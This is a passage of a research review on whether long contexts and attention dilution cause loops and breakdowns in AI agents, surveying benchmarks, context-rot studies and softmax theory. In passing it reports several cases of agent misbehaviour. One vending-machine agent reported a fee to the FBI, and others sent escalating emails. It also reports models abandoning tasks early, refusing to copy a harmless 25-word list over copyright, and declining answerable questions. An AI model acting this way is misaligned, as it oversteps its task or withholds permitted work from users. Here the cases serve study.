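# Long contexts and attention dilution as causes of loops and breakdowns in AI agents

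## The claim that long contexts cause agent breakdowns, and the terms needed to test it

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a command line, and works on a task by taking many actions in a row. On long tasks, some agents repeat an action that has already failed to help, lose track of the task, or fill their output with alarm and despair. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a run in which a model managing a simulated vending machine misjudged when its orders would arrive, declared the business dead and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

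A popular explanation for agent breakdowns is that the text the model has to read has grown too long for it to use well. Anthropic says in an engineering post that models tend to lose coherence on lengthy tasks as this text fills the available space. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the symptoms: the agent retries approaches it has already noted as failures, its tool calls become less precise, and its replies grow shorter and less coherent. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) makes the same connection but leaves the mechanism to future work. None of these sources tests the claim in the passage that makes it. The claim may still be right, but it combines several separate claims.

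### How an agent works

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, units of text that are each roughly three quarters of an English word, and produces more tokens. It retains nothing between calls, so the text it receives must include anything it needs from earlier ones. This text, called the context, contains the instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the record of what the agent has done so far. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, assembles the context and runs the tools.

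*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness sends the context to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the request and its output to the end of the context, and sends the whole text back. A step is one action together with its result. The cycle continues until the model gives a final answer. Each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the context only grows within a cycle.

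An agent's history cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so Codex compacts the history once it passes a set threshold, replacing it with a shorter version. The vending-machine harness uses a cruder method, passing on only the most recent tokens, 30,000 in most of the experiments. Anthropic has also used resets, in which a fresh agent starts with an empty context and a written handoff from the previous agent.

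### Four quantities that rise together

Suppose a coding agent starts with a context of 10,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000 more, and one action in five fails. The harness never compacts the context. This pattern is typical, though the numbers are invented.

| Step | Tokens in context at this step | Total tokens read so far | Failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 2 |
| 20 | 48,000 | 580,000 | 4 |
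| 40 | 88,000 | 1,960,000 | 8 |
| 80 | 168,000 | 7,120,000 | 16 |

Suppose the agent starts looping at step 80, after sixteen failures and with 168,000 tokens in its context. The cause could be the long context, the repeated failures, or a small risk of breakdown at every step. The run fits all three explanations equally well, and a thousand runs like it would not distinguish between them.

Total tokens read is the easiest of these quantities to confuse with context length. It grows with the square of the number of steps, because the harness sends the whole history again at each step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this repeated input, rather than the text the models write, accounts for most of the cost of coding agents. But if an agent fails after reading 20 million tokens in total, its context may still have been short when it failed. A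 typical vending-machine run consumed about 25 million tokens, although the agent's view of its history was capped at 30,000 tokens.

Real runs show the same tangle. In the 1,000 runs of *AgentProcessBench* (2026), unsuccessful runs contained a higher proportion of incorrect steps, and in three of the four task sets they were also longer. Task difficulty can produce both. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. When they compared runs on the same task, the relation reversed: successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, which is enough to make length look harmful. (The second comparison has a weakness of its own, since it sets different agents against each other, and the better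 agents may simply be the more thorough ones.)

Breakdowns can also make contexts longer. Bai and colleagues had each agent attempt each problem four times. In the more expensive attempts, the agents viewed and edited the same files again far more often, which lengthens the context. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *DeLoop* that runs of the small model Qwen3-8B that contained a loop had 10.5 more actions on average than runs without one, and transcripts 11,000 tokens longer. A long context at the end of a failed run is therefore poor evidence that length caused the failure. A test should use the context's length when the trouble began.

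### What counts as a breakdown

Khanal and colleagues define a meltdown as a change from coherent work, even if mistaken, to incoherent behavior. An agent can therefore fail a task without melting down. Mehtiyev and Assunção found twelve tasks that needed only small repairs but that none of the 19 agents solved. The best agents located the right file every time and wrote fixes that ran and passed their own checks. In ten of the twelve cases, the failure came from poor architectural judgment, typically repairing a symptom instead of its cause. A fall in accuracy alone is not a breakdown, and a benchmark that records only right and wrong answers cannot detect one.

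Researchers also use the word for outcomes that have little in common. The simplest is word-for-word repetition, in which the model repeats a phrase or symbol over and over within one reply.

Repeated actions need a separate definition, since each reply may be well formed. Chen and colleagues treat each step as a pair, the tool call and the result it returned, and count a step as a loop if the same pair has occurred earlier in the run. Rerunning a test after a repair does not count if the result is new. This definition is stricter than everyday usage because the result must match too, but looser because a single harmless repeat is enough. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) starts counting only at the third execution of the same action in the same state. It still found repeats in 44 of 134 household tasks in a text simulation, and 14 of those 44 ended in success. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) also includes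 cycles in which an agent alternates between two calls, and treats lack of progress, rather than repetition alone, as the main signal.

Agents sometimes loop simply because they are following instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) told two agents to answer each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens, and the agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work during it. The loop wasted resources, but it was hardly a breakdown.

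Disordered action is close to the opposite of a loop. Khanal and colleagues detect it through entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its calls over different tools. If *p* is the share of recent calls that went to a given tool, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

summed over the tools. They compute it over five calls and report a meltdown when it is rising and exceeds 1.711 bits. Five calls to one tool give 0 bits. Five calls spread over three tools give at most 1.52, so the alarm can sound only when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls. An agent stuck on one search would never trigger it, although their verbal definition of a meltdown includes looping over the same calls. Their harness also stopped any run in which the same call occurred three times within six steps, which removed many plain loops before they could develop.

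This affects how to interpret the results of Khanal and colleagues. The two models with the best scores on their longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, also had the highest meltdown rates on those tasks, 19% and 13%. They suggest that capable models pursue ambitious strategies that sometimes end in meltdown. Another possibility is that capable models use more tools. *UltraHorizon* (2025) describes agents that narrow to a few familiar actions, and reports that the entropy of the model GLM-4.5 fell as its runs went on. The two papers may measure the entropy of different things, but a researcher who looks only for rising entropy will miss agents that narrow in this way.

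Agents can also give up early. Anthropic uses the term "context anxiety" for models that wrap up their work as they near their estimated context limit. The trigger is the model's estimate of the remaining space, which may be wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI company Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 leave tasks unfinished for this reason even with ample room left. The behavior also depends on the model, as Anthropic found it largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5.

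Distressed or escalating text, the most striking outcome, does not require a long context. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models puzzles and rejected their answers over three to eight turns. Google's Gemma 27B expressed a high level of distress in more than 70% of the eight-turn conversations. Some of Gemma's replies became incoherent, but Google's Gemini models reproached themselves in complete, grammatical sentences, which shows that a model can express distress without becoming incoherent.

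Evidence about one of these outcomes may not apply to another, because they differ in their triggers and in which models show them. A detector built for one can miss another. The same cause can also lead to different outcomes. In the vending-machine runs, the same mistake about delivery times led one model to send escalating emails, a second to write out its tool calls as plain text for about 1,300 messages, and a third to express despair.

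### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the claim that long contexts cause breakdowns becomes an argument:

1. Models use long contexts worse than short ones.
2. The reason is attention dilution or a limit on length generalization.
3. The harm takes the form of loops and incoherence, not only wrong answers.
4. Breakdowns in real runs begin when the context is long.
5. Steps taken and failures met do not explain the timing better.

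Premise 1 concerns what practitioners call context rot, a fall in reliability as the context grows even though the task stays the same. Premise 2 offers two mechanisms, attention dilution and poor length generalization. Attention is the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one, and dilution is the reduction in a relevant token's weight as more tokens compete for it. Length generalization is how well a model works on inputs longer than those in its training. The broad claim could be true even if premise 2 is false, since some other mechanism might be responsible. But it does depend on premise 3, which informal versions of the argument pass over too quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, goes directly from weakened attention to agents that retry failed approaches. An agent that overlooks a relevant line might do that, but it might also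 give a wrong answer and stop.

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because breakdowns would be much more common in long runs even if context length had no effect. With a constant 1% chance of breakdown at each step, about 10% of runs would have broken down by step 10 and about 55% by step 80. A test of the claim should therefore measure the hazard, which is the chance that a breakdown begins at the next step given that none has begun yet. The claim predicts that if two runs are at the same step and have had the same number of failures, the one with the longer context has the higher hazard.

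Premise 5 covers that comparison, and the competing explanations are serious. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes how small error rates per step compound as tasks lengthen. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) attributes endless repetition and early stopping to unchecked assumptions, such as which folder the agent is working in. Failure may also trigger repetition directly. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash often responded to a failed or empty tool call by issuing the identical call at the next step, a kind of repetition that doesn't require a long history. It repeated at least one call in 30% to 45% of tasks when it planned one step at a time, and in 2% to 6% when it planned further ahead.

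The claim still leaves unclear whether the danger lies in approaching a limit or passing it, and which limit is meant. An agent approaching the end of its window reads more text at every step, so any harm from length should build up gradually. Once the context passes the harness's threshold, the harness shortens it by replacing earlier text with a summary. If the agent then repeats a search because the summary left it out, the problem is that the record is too short, and a larger window might help. The context lengths used in training set a separate limit, which may be well below the window's size.

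The claim is also ambiguous about whether a long context is enough on its own to cause a breakdown. The more plausible version is that length is one risk factor, alongside failures, task difficulty and the model's training. A single case can't settle this version, because a breakdown at 180,000 tokens and one at 8,000 are both compatible with it. In the stronger version, which hardly anyone means, every run beyond some length would break down, so one coherent run beyond that length would refute it.

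## Effective context length and context rot

The first premise of the argument is that models use long contexts worse than short ones. A model's context window can't settle the matter, because it gives only the amount of text the model will accept. Researchers instead measure the effective context length, the greatest length at which a model still performs a given task to a given standard. If S(L) is the model's score when its input is L tokens long, and τ is the pass mark, then

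L_eff = max { L : S(L) > τ },

where L ranges over the lengths the researchers tried.

A model's effective context length depends on the task and pass mark that researchers choose. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and 16 other models on 13 tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The pass mark was 85.6%, the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, on 4,000-token inputs. GPT-4 averaged 87.0% at 64,000 tokens and 81.2% at 128,000, so its effective length was 64,000 tokens, half of its context window. A pass mark of 95% would have reduced that to 16,000, and a pass mark of 80% would have raised it to 128,000.

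Changing the task has the same effect. Hsieh and colleagues also graded each kind of task separately, again with Llama 2's score as the pass mark. These are GPT-4's results:

| Task | Pass mark (%) | Score at 32,000 tokens | Score at 64,000 | Score at 128,000 | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted facts | 96.9 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 84.8 | 32,000 |
| Tracing chains of variables | 89.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 128,000 |
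| Picking out frequent words | 84.8 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 64,000 |
| Answering questions | 49.7 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 128,000 |

GPT-4 passes at 128,000 tokens with a score of 59% on answering questions, but fails at 64,000 tokens with a score of 91% on finding planted facts. The pass marks reflect Llama 2's performance, which was poor on the questions and good on the planted facts. Calling a model "good up to 64,000 tokens" therefore means little without stating the task and the pass mark.

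Effective length is also a poor measure of context rot, which is about how fast performance falls. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model LWM lost 13 points in the RULER tests and Mistral 7B lost 18. LWM lost less but had the shorter effective length, below 4,000 tokens compared with Mistral's 16,000, because its score started lower. The rate of decline matters more than the point where a score crosses a threshold when the question is whether a growing history changes an agent's behavior.

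### From a forum comment to a study

The term "context rot" comes from a comment on the forum Hacker News, which Willison (2025) reposted on June 18. The commenter wrote that output quality falls off rapidly as the context grows, "especially if it grows with lots of distractions and dead ends", and that even with good material, the rot starts to show at around 100,000 tokens in Gemini 2.5. The comment suggests two possible causes, the length of the context and the record of failed attempts that accumulates in a long session.

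Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) appeared less than a month later and focused on length. The comment used the term first, though some later pieces, including hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), credit Chroma with it. Chroma has a stake in the answer because it sells search software for AI applications, which is more useful if long contexts work badly, but it published the code for its experiments.

According to a researcher's short account of the project, also titled *Context Rot*, the study began when the researcher ran SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software, to see where agents might benefit from looking up instructions. The agent made stranger choices as a run went on, repeating the same mistake and forgetting critical information. Because long agent runs differ from short ones in more than length, Chroma designed tests without agents, in which the task stays the same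 while the surrounding text grows.

### Finding a sentence in a long text

Most of Chroma's experiments adapt the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and ask a model a question that the sentence answers. The plain version had become too easy, as GPT-4 had already scored 100% on it at 128,000 tokens. NoLiMa, a benchmark from early 2025, made the test harder by removing the words that the question and needle share. For example, when asked who had been to Helsinki, a model had to find a sentence about someone living next to the Kiasma museum. Chroma wanted to vary only the wording, but most NoLiMa questions also require outside knowledge, in this case that the Kiasma is in Helsinki.

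Chroma used two haystacks, one of Paul Graham's essays and one of research papers. For each, it wrote one question and eight needles, some of which answered the question more directly than others. It measured how close each needle was to its question by cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts. The values ranged from about 0.45 to 0.83. Chroma then tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths and with the needle in 11 positions.

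At short lengths, the stronger models found even needles whose wording only loosely matched the question. Accuracy fell as the haystack grew, and it fell faster for these needles. The question and the needle stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the drop. The needle's position made no notable difference, although earlier studies had found that models overlook information in the middle of a long text. The effect of wording is a problem for agents because the log line that explains a failure may share no words with the error message.

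Chroma next added distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question. The needle contained the best writing tip from a college classmate. One distractor contained a tip from a college professor, and another contained a tip from the classmate, but one the narrator no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Distractors did more damage in longer texts, even when their number stayed the same.

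The models also failed in different ways. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one. In an agent, only the first kind of error looks like a loop, since an agent that wrongly concludes that a file never mentions a setting may search the file again, while one that trusts an outdated line will act on it.

Models did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay. Chroma had expected a stray sentence to stand out more in the coherent essay. The result held across all 18 models, although the researcher described the gain as slight. Shuffling doesn't change the number of tokens, so length alone can't explain the difference. The simplest version of attention dilution, which only counts competing tokens, would not predict it. The haystack's topic had a less consistent effect.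 In the essays, models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, but in the research papers the topic hardly mattered.

Chroma also tested memory of past conversations, using 306 questions about a user's chats from the benchmark LongMemEval. It gave each model either the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, and reasoning before answering narrowed the gap but did not close it. The Claude models showed the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did.

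This test is the closest of Chroma's tests to what an agent does with its own history, but it is also the least controlled. The full history adds similar conversations and makes the model search for the relevant information, so the gap shows that trimming helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from reducing length.

### Copying a list of repeated words

These tests all ask for a short answer, but Chroma's copying test requires an output as long as the text to be copied. The model must exactly reproduce a list that repeats one word, such as "apple", and contains a single odd one, such as "apples". Chroma used seven pairs of words and made 1,090 lists for each pair by varying the position of the odd word and the length of the list, with 12 lengths from 25 to 10,000 words. It turned reasoning off, or set it to the minimum the model allowed, and scored each copy by how many single-character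 edits would turn it into the original.

In a copying test, the context grows as the model writes, because the model rereads its own output. By the end of a 10,000-word list, the context holds about 20,000 words, half of them written by the model, so the test can't separate the effect of long input from that of long output. This is a weakness in a study of input length, but it makes the test relevant to agents, whose contexts also fill up with text the model wrote. Needle tests leave that out.

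Accuracy fell with length in every model. Some models dropped the odd word or moved it, and they placed it best when it came near the beginning of the list. Other outputs were much odder:

| Output | Models | List length |
|---|---|---|
| The common word repeated up to the output limit | GPT-4 Turbo | 50 to 250 words |
| Words that are not in the list | Gemini models | Typically from 500 to 750 words |
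| Refusals, or comments with no attempt at copying | Claude Opus 4 (2.89% of attempts), GPT-4.1 (2.55%) | Typically from 2,500 words |
| Unrelated text | Qwen3-8B (4.21% of tasks not attempted) | From about 5,000 words |

While copying a list of the word "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro produced what looks like part of a news URL about sheriff's deputies in Orange County. Qwen3-8B, given 5,000 words, wrote that it was not in the mood, needed to chill out and might go to the beach, then repeated the passage over and over. Claude Opus 4 refused to copy one list, apparently only 25 words long, because doing so might reproduce copyrighted material.

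These outputs are the first evidence here for premise 3, that a long context leads to loops and incoherence as well as wrong answers. They occurred at lengths far below the models' context windows. In the needle tests, which ran up to the full windows, models refused only 69 of 194,480 requests. If long input alone caused strange behavior, the needle tests should have shown more of it. This suggests that long output or the repetitive material is the more likely cause.

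GPT-4 Turbo's results are hard to reconcile with an explanation based on length. The model kept writing until it reached the output limit with lists of 50 to 250 words, got the count about right at 500, and stopped too early on longer lists. In the Claude models, by contrast, failing to stop became common as the lists grew.

The repetitive material is also a problem, because a model that keeps writing "apple" after reading 5,000 apples may just be continuing the pattern, especially when it has been told to repeat it. Copying 10,000 words of ordinary prose would be a fairer test of length, but none of the seven word pairs provides that comparison. Hsieh and colleagues had seen related behavior without any instruction to copy. When asked for the most common words in a 128,000-token list, Yi-34B mostly repeated the worked example from the start of its prompt, which it never did with short lists.

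Chroma excluded outputs with no attempt at the task from its scores, including a long string of dashes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is reasonable for measuring copying accuracy, but it means the accuracy curves omit some of the outputs that most resemble a breakdown.

### Length without distraction

In Chroma's needle and memory tests, a longer text always gave the model more to search and more distractions. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove both problems. They used short problems from standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and added an easy task of their own, summing three of fifty listed numbers. They split each problem into the evidence and the question, and put filler between them.

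In a separate test of retrieval, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With essays as filler and an input of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems perfectly, the same number as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

To make the filler less distracting, Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. In one example, a model given 25,000 spaces correctly worked out that *x2* equals 100, then wrote three lines later that it did not have the value of *x2*. Even when they moved the evidence next to the question, with all the spaces in front, 30,000 spaces lowered accuracy by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B.

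Finally, they masked the filler. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, just as in the short version, except that the two stood 30,000 positions apart. The scores, in percent correct, were:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
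| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so attention dilution can't explain these losses. The remaining explanation is the distance between the evidence and the question, and Du and colleagues suspect a bias toward the positions most common in training. However, Llama lost 50 points on programming with masked filler and only 19 with visible spaces. If masking only removed distraction, it should not have made the loss larger. The model may also handle large masked gaps badly.

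The claim of perfect retrieval applies only to these two small models, and 30,000 tokens nearly fills Mistral's 32,000-token window. Length did much less harm to larger models, usually only a small amount. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still summed the numbers without error. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. Du and colleagues did not measure retrieval in the larger models, which sometimes refused to recite a long input, so the study leaves open whether failed retrieval contributed to the harm.

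Much of the harm is reversible. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence first and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this raised its score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The same procedure also raised the score on problems without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so some of the gain has nothing to do with length. The rest suggests that the model could still find the evidence in the long text and could use it once the prompt was short.

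### Where current models stand

Chroma's results describe the models of July 2025, and the researcher acknowledges that more training may make performance steadier. Top models now normally have context windows of about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists one million for Anthropic's newest public model, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

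Anthropic's 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5 include scores on GraphWalks, a test in which the prompt describes a network of linked nodes. In the breadth-first search task, the model has to follow links outward from a starting node, and in the parents task, it has to list the nodes that link directly to a given one. Agentpedia, a website for developers, reports that Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on the search task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. On the parents task at one million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.3.

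With a pass mark of 85, Mythos 5 passes the parents task at a million tokens but fails the search task, which is another reason a single effective length means little. Length alone doesn't explain the 12 points that Mythos 5 lost on the search task. As Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks prompt contains a larger network, so the search itself gets harder. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both faced the same networks, and the older one lost 18 points. The parents score matters most for premise 1, because it shows that a 2026 model made very few errors on a task that needs only direct links, at a length several times greater than most of the windows in the RULER study.

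These figures come from one company and one test, so they can't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 compares. They are also slightly out of date for Claude, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer versions on November 9. General rankings are less helpful than they were, because the version of Artificial Analysis' index that ranks Fable 5.2 leaves out the firm's long-context reasoning test, AA-LCR. The version in its *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page on a model from September 2026, included the test.

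### From single answers to agents

Premise 1 holds in that added text often makes models less accurate even when the task stays the same. The size of the effect varies widely with the model, the task and the kind of text. It is harder to say how much this matters for an agent, because all of these tests score one reply to one prompt. An agent that overlooks a line can open the file again, which takes an extra step. But its mistakes also go into its history, where later steps may build on them. A ten-point drop in single-answer accuracy could therefore lead to a few wasted steps or a failed run.

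The filler also differs, because nearly everything in an agent's history concerns its task, while essays and blank spaces have nothing to do with the question. An old version of a file or the record of a failed repair is much more like one of Chroma's distractors, so the needle tests may understate the trouble agents face. But dead ends accumulate along with the text, which brings back the ambiguity in the original forum comment.

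Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks. The model's window is one million tokens, so the figure must include text from more than one context. The claim may be good evidence that the agent, with its notes and harness, can work for a long time, but it isn't evidence of how the model behaves when a single context is nearly full.

A better test for agents would keep the task fixed and increase only the amount of text the agent has to read during it, as LOCA-bench does. It would also need to record how agents fail, not only how often.

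## Attention dilution and the limits of length generalization

Attention dilution and poor length generalization call for different remedies. Training on longer texts should fix poor length generalization. But if dilution follows from the mathematics of attention, it could persist however long the training texts are.

### How attention thins out

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. Before the model produces a token, each head compares the current position with every token in the context and gives each one a score, which is high when the two match well. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights, which are all positive and add up to 1. If the scores are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the weight of token i is

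wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the information stored at each token, so a token with a weight of 0.9 affects the result far more than one with a weight of 0.01.

Suppose that one token is relevant, that the other n − 1 tokens have equal scores, and that the relevant token's score is higher by a gap g. Its weight is then

w = e^g / (e^g + n − 1).

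A gap of 10 gives e^g ≈ 22,000, which easily outweighs the competition in a short text but not in a long one:

| Tokens in context | Weight of the relevant token when g = 10 | Gap needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

The last column comes from setting the weight to one half, which requires e^g = n − 1, or g = ln(n − 1).

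Dilution is less alarming than the middle column suggests, because under the formula, going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles the gap that the head needs. A model that learned to separate relevant tokens more sharply could keep up. But real contexts can also contain rival tokens that match as well as the relevant one, and each rival takes as much weight as 22,000 ordinary tokens. Adding a single rival to the 1,000-token context would cut the relevant token's weight from 0.96 to 0.49. The content of the extra text can therefore matter more than its length.

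### What the dispersion theorem proves

A model could escape dilution altogether if its gaps kept widening as the context grew. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that standard models can't do this indefinitely. They assume that the model has a finite vocabulary, that its layers are continuous functions, and that each head applies softmax to every token in the context. They also assume that the temperature θ, a number that divides the scores before softmax, is above zero. (In the formulas above, θ is 1.)

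The proof shows that the scores have fixed limits. With a finite vocabulary, the numbers that represent the tokens start out within a bounded range. Continuous layers keep them within a bounded range, and so does attention, since an average can't lie outside the range of the things it averages. Every score therefore falls between a minimum and a maximum that do not depend on the length of the text. If δ is the difference between the two, no token's weight can exceed

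e^(δ/θ) / n,

which shrinks toward zero as n grows. For any weight ε, however small, every token falls below it once n > e^(δ/θ) / ε.

The theorem guarantees dispersion at some length, but that length grows exponentially with δ, which varies widely between heads. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two of Google's Gemma models as they read about 4,000 tokens of code. The smaller model's average was 5.7, which means no token can hold half of a head's weight beyond about 600 tokens. Its largest δ was 14.8, which raises that limit to about 5 million tokens. The larger model's largest δ was 32.7, which raises it to more than 300 trillion.

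These limits are also only upper bounds. A token's weight can fall much sooner, and the theorem does not specify how much weight a model needs. A head with a small δ may need to average over many tokens anyway, so dispersion does it little harm. The theorem therefore doesn't give the length at which a real model fails.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. They then lowered the softmax temperature whenever the attention weights were too spread out, so that the top scores received more of the weight. Accuracy on the largest sets rose only to 14.0%. They acknowledge that the method was rough, but the small gain suggests that flat weights were not the only problem. Sharpening helps little if a wrong item has the highest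 score, and a larger set contains more wrong items that could score highest.

### Retrieval from a million tokens

The most direct evidence that dilution harms a language model comes from *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* by Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026). They trained a small model, BlockSearch, to read a collection of documents and a question, then reply with the four-digit code of the document that answers the question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on collections ranging from 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens) to 10,000 (about 950,000 tokens). Position numbers restarted with each document, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the results.

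Gollapudi and colleagues also measured how much of the output of layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit, came from the right document. For comparison, they tested a conventional retriever built from the same base model, which compares the question with each document separately. On web search questions from the dataset MS MARCO, the results were:

| Documents | BlockSearch, % correct | Right document's share of layer 19 output | Conventional retriever, % correct |
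|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 0.91 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 0.74 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 0.19 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 0.06 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20.2 |

The total size of the layer's output shrank by only about 36%, so information from wrong documents had largely replaced information from the right one. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 still ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, even though the model answered only 18.8% correctly.

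Attention dilution, which Gollapudi and colleagues blame, explains only part of the drop in attention they measured. In the six heads of layer 19 that carried the retrieval signal, the right document's share of attention fell from 82% to 0.2% as the number of documents grew twentyfold. Its odds relative to the other documents fell by a factor of about 2,800. The added documents account for a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of 140 came from a narrowing gap between the right document's score and the others' scores. If the gap had held, the right document would have kept about 19% of the attention.

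The narrowing gap has at least two possible causes. Dilution in earlier layers may have spoiled the comparison before it reached layer 19, or the model may have performed poorly with far more documents than it saw in training. The measurements don't distinguish between them.

The task also became harder. For each question, the full collection included 24 near misses, which are documents that looked relevant but were not the answer. The smaller collections drew their extra documents at random from the full one, so with 500 documents there was only about one near miss for every four questions. The conventional retriever, which has no attention to dilute across documents, still fell to 20.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training on the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. Its final score is close to the retriever's, so its drop is weak evidence of dilution.

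A second set of questions, HotpotQA, provides stronger evidence. With 10,000 documents, the conventional retriever still answered 79.5% correctly while BlockSearch answered 0.5%, a gap too large for the difficulty of the task to explain.

### Neutral text and rival statements

In that study, the number of near misses rose with the length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, varied the two separately. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. Liu kept the length the same and surrounded the statement with either neutral filler, such as random words, or statements of the same form about other things.

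With neutral filler, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was statements of the same form as the key statement, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu also measured how much attention the key statement received. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, depending on the model, while text length explained 2% to 8%.

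The results with neutral filler count against the simplest version of dilution, in which every added token reduces accuracy, but they fit the formula if neutral tokens have very low scores. The results with competing statements are harder to interpret because some of those statements gave the river a different code and, as Liu describes the task, nothing in the text marks which code is correct. With one contradiction, even a perfect reader would be right only half the time. The five models' accuracy ranged from 25% to 52% in texts with at least one contradiction, and from 97% to 100% in these short texts when there were no contradictions. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether statements that are similar but not contradictory reduce accuracy at greater lengths.

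Liu did not intervene on attention, so its correlation with accuracy does not establish that lost attention caused the errors. An agent's history also contains contradictions, such as old and new versions of a file, but unlike in Liu's task, the order of events usually shows which version is current.

### Changing softmax to test the cause

If dilution causes these failures, a version of attention that resists dilution should prevent them, so trying one also tests whether dilution is the cause.

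Length-aware softmax is the simpler remedy. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s ln n, where s is a constant that the model learns. The relevant token's weight becomes

w = n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1),

which approaches 1 as the context grows, provided that g is greater than 1/s. With s = 0.43, a gap of 2.3 secures half the weight at any length, whereas ordinary softmax needs 13.8 at a million tokens. The logarithm has some support from data. When Nakanishi let a small model learn a separate multiplier for each context length, the learned values followed a logarithmic curve.

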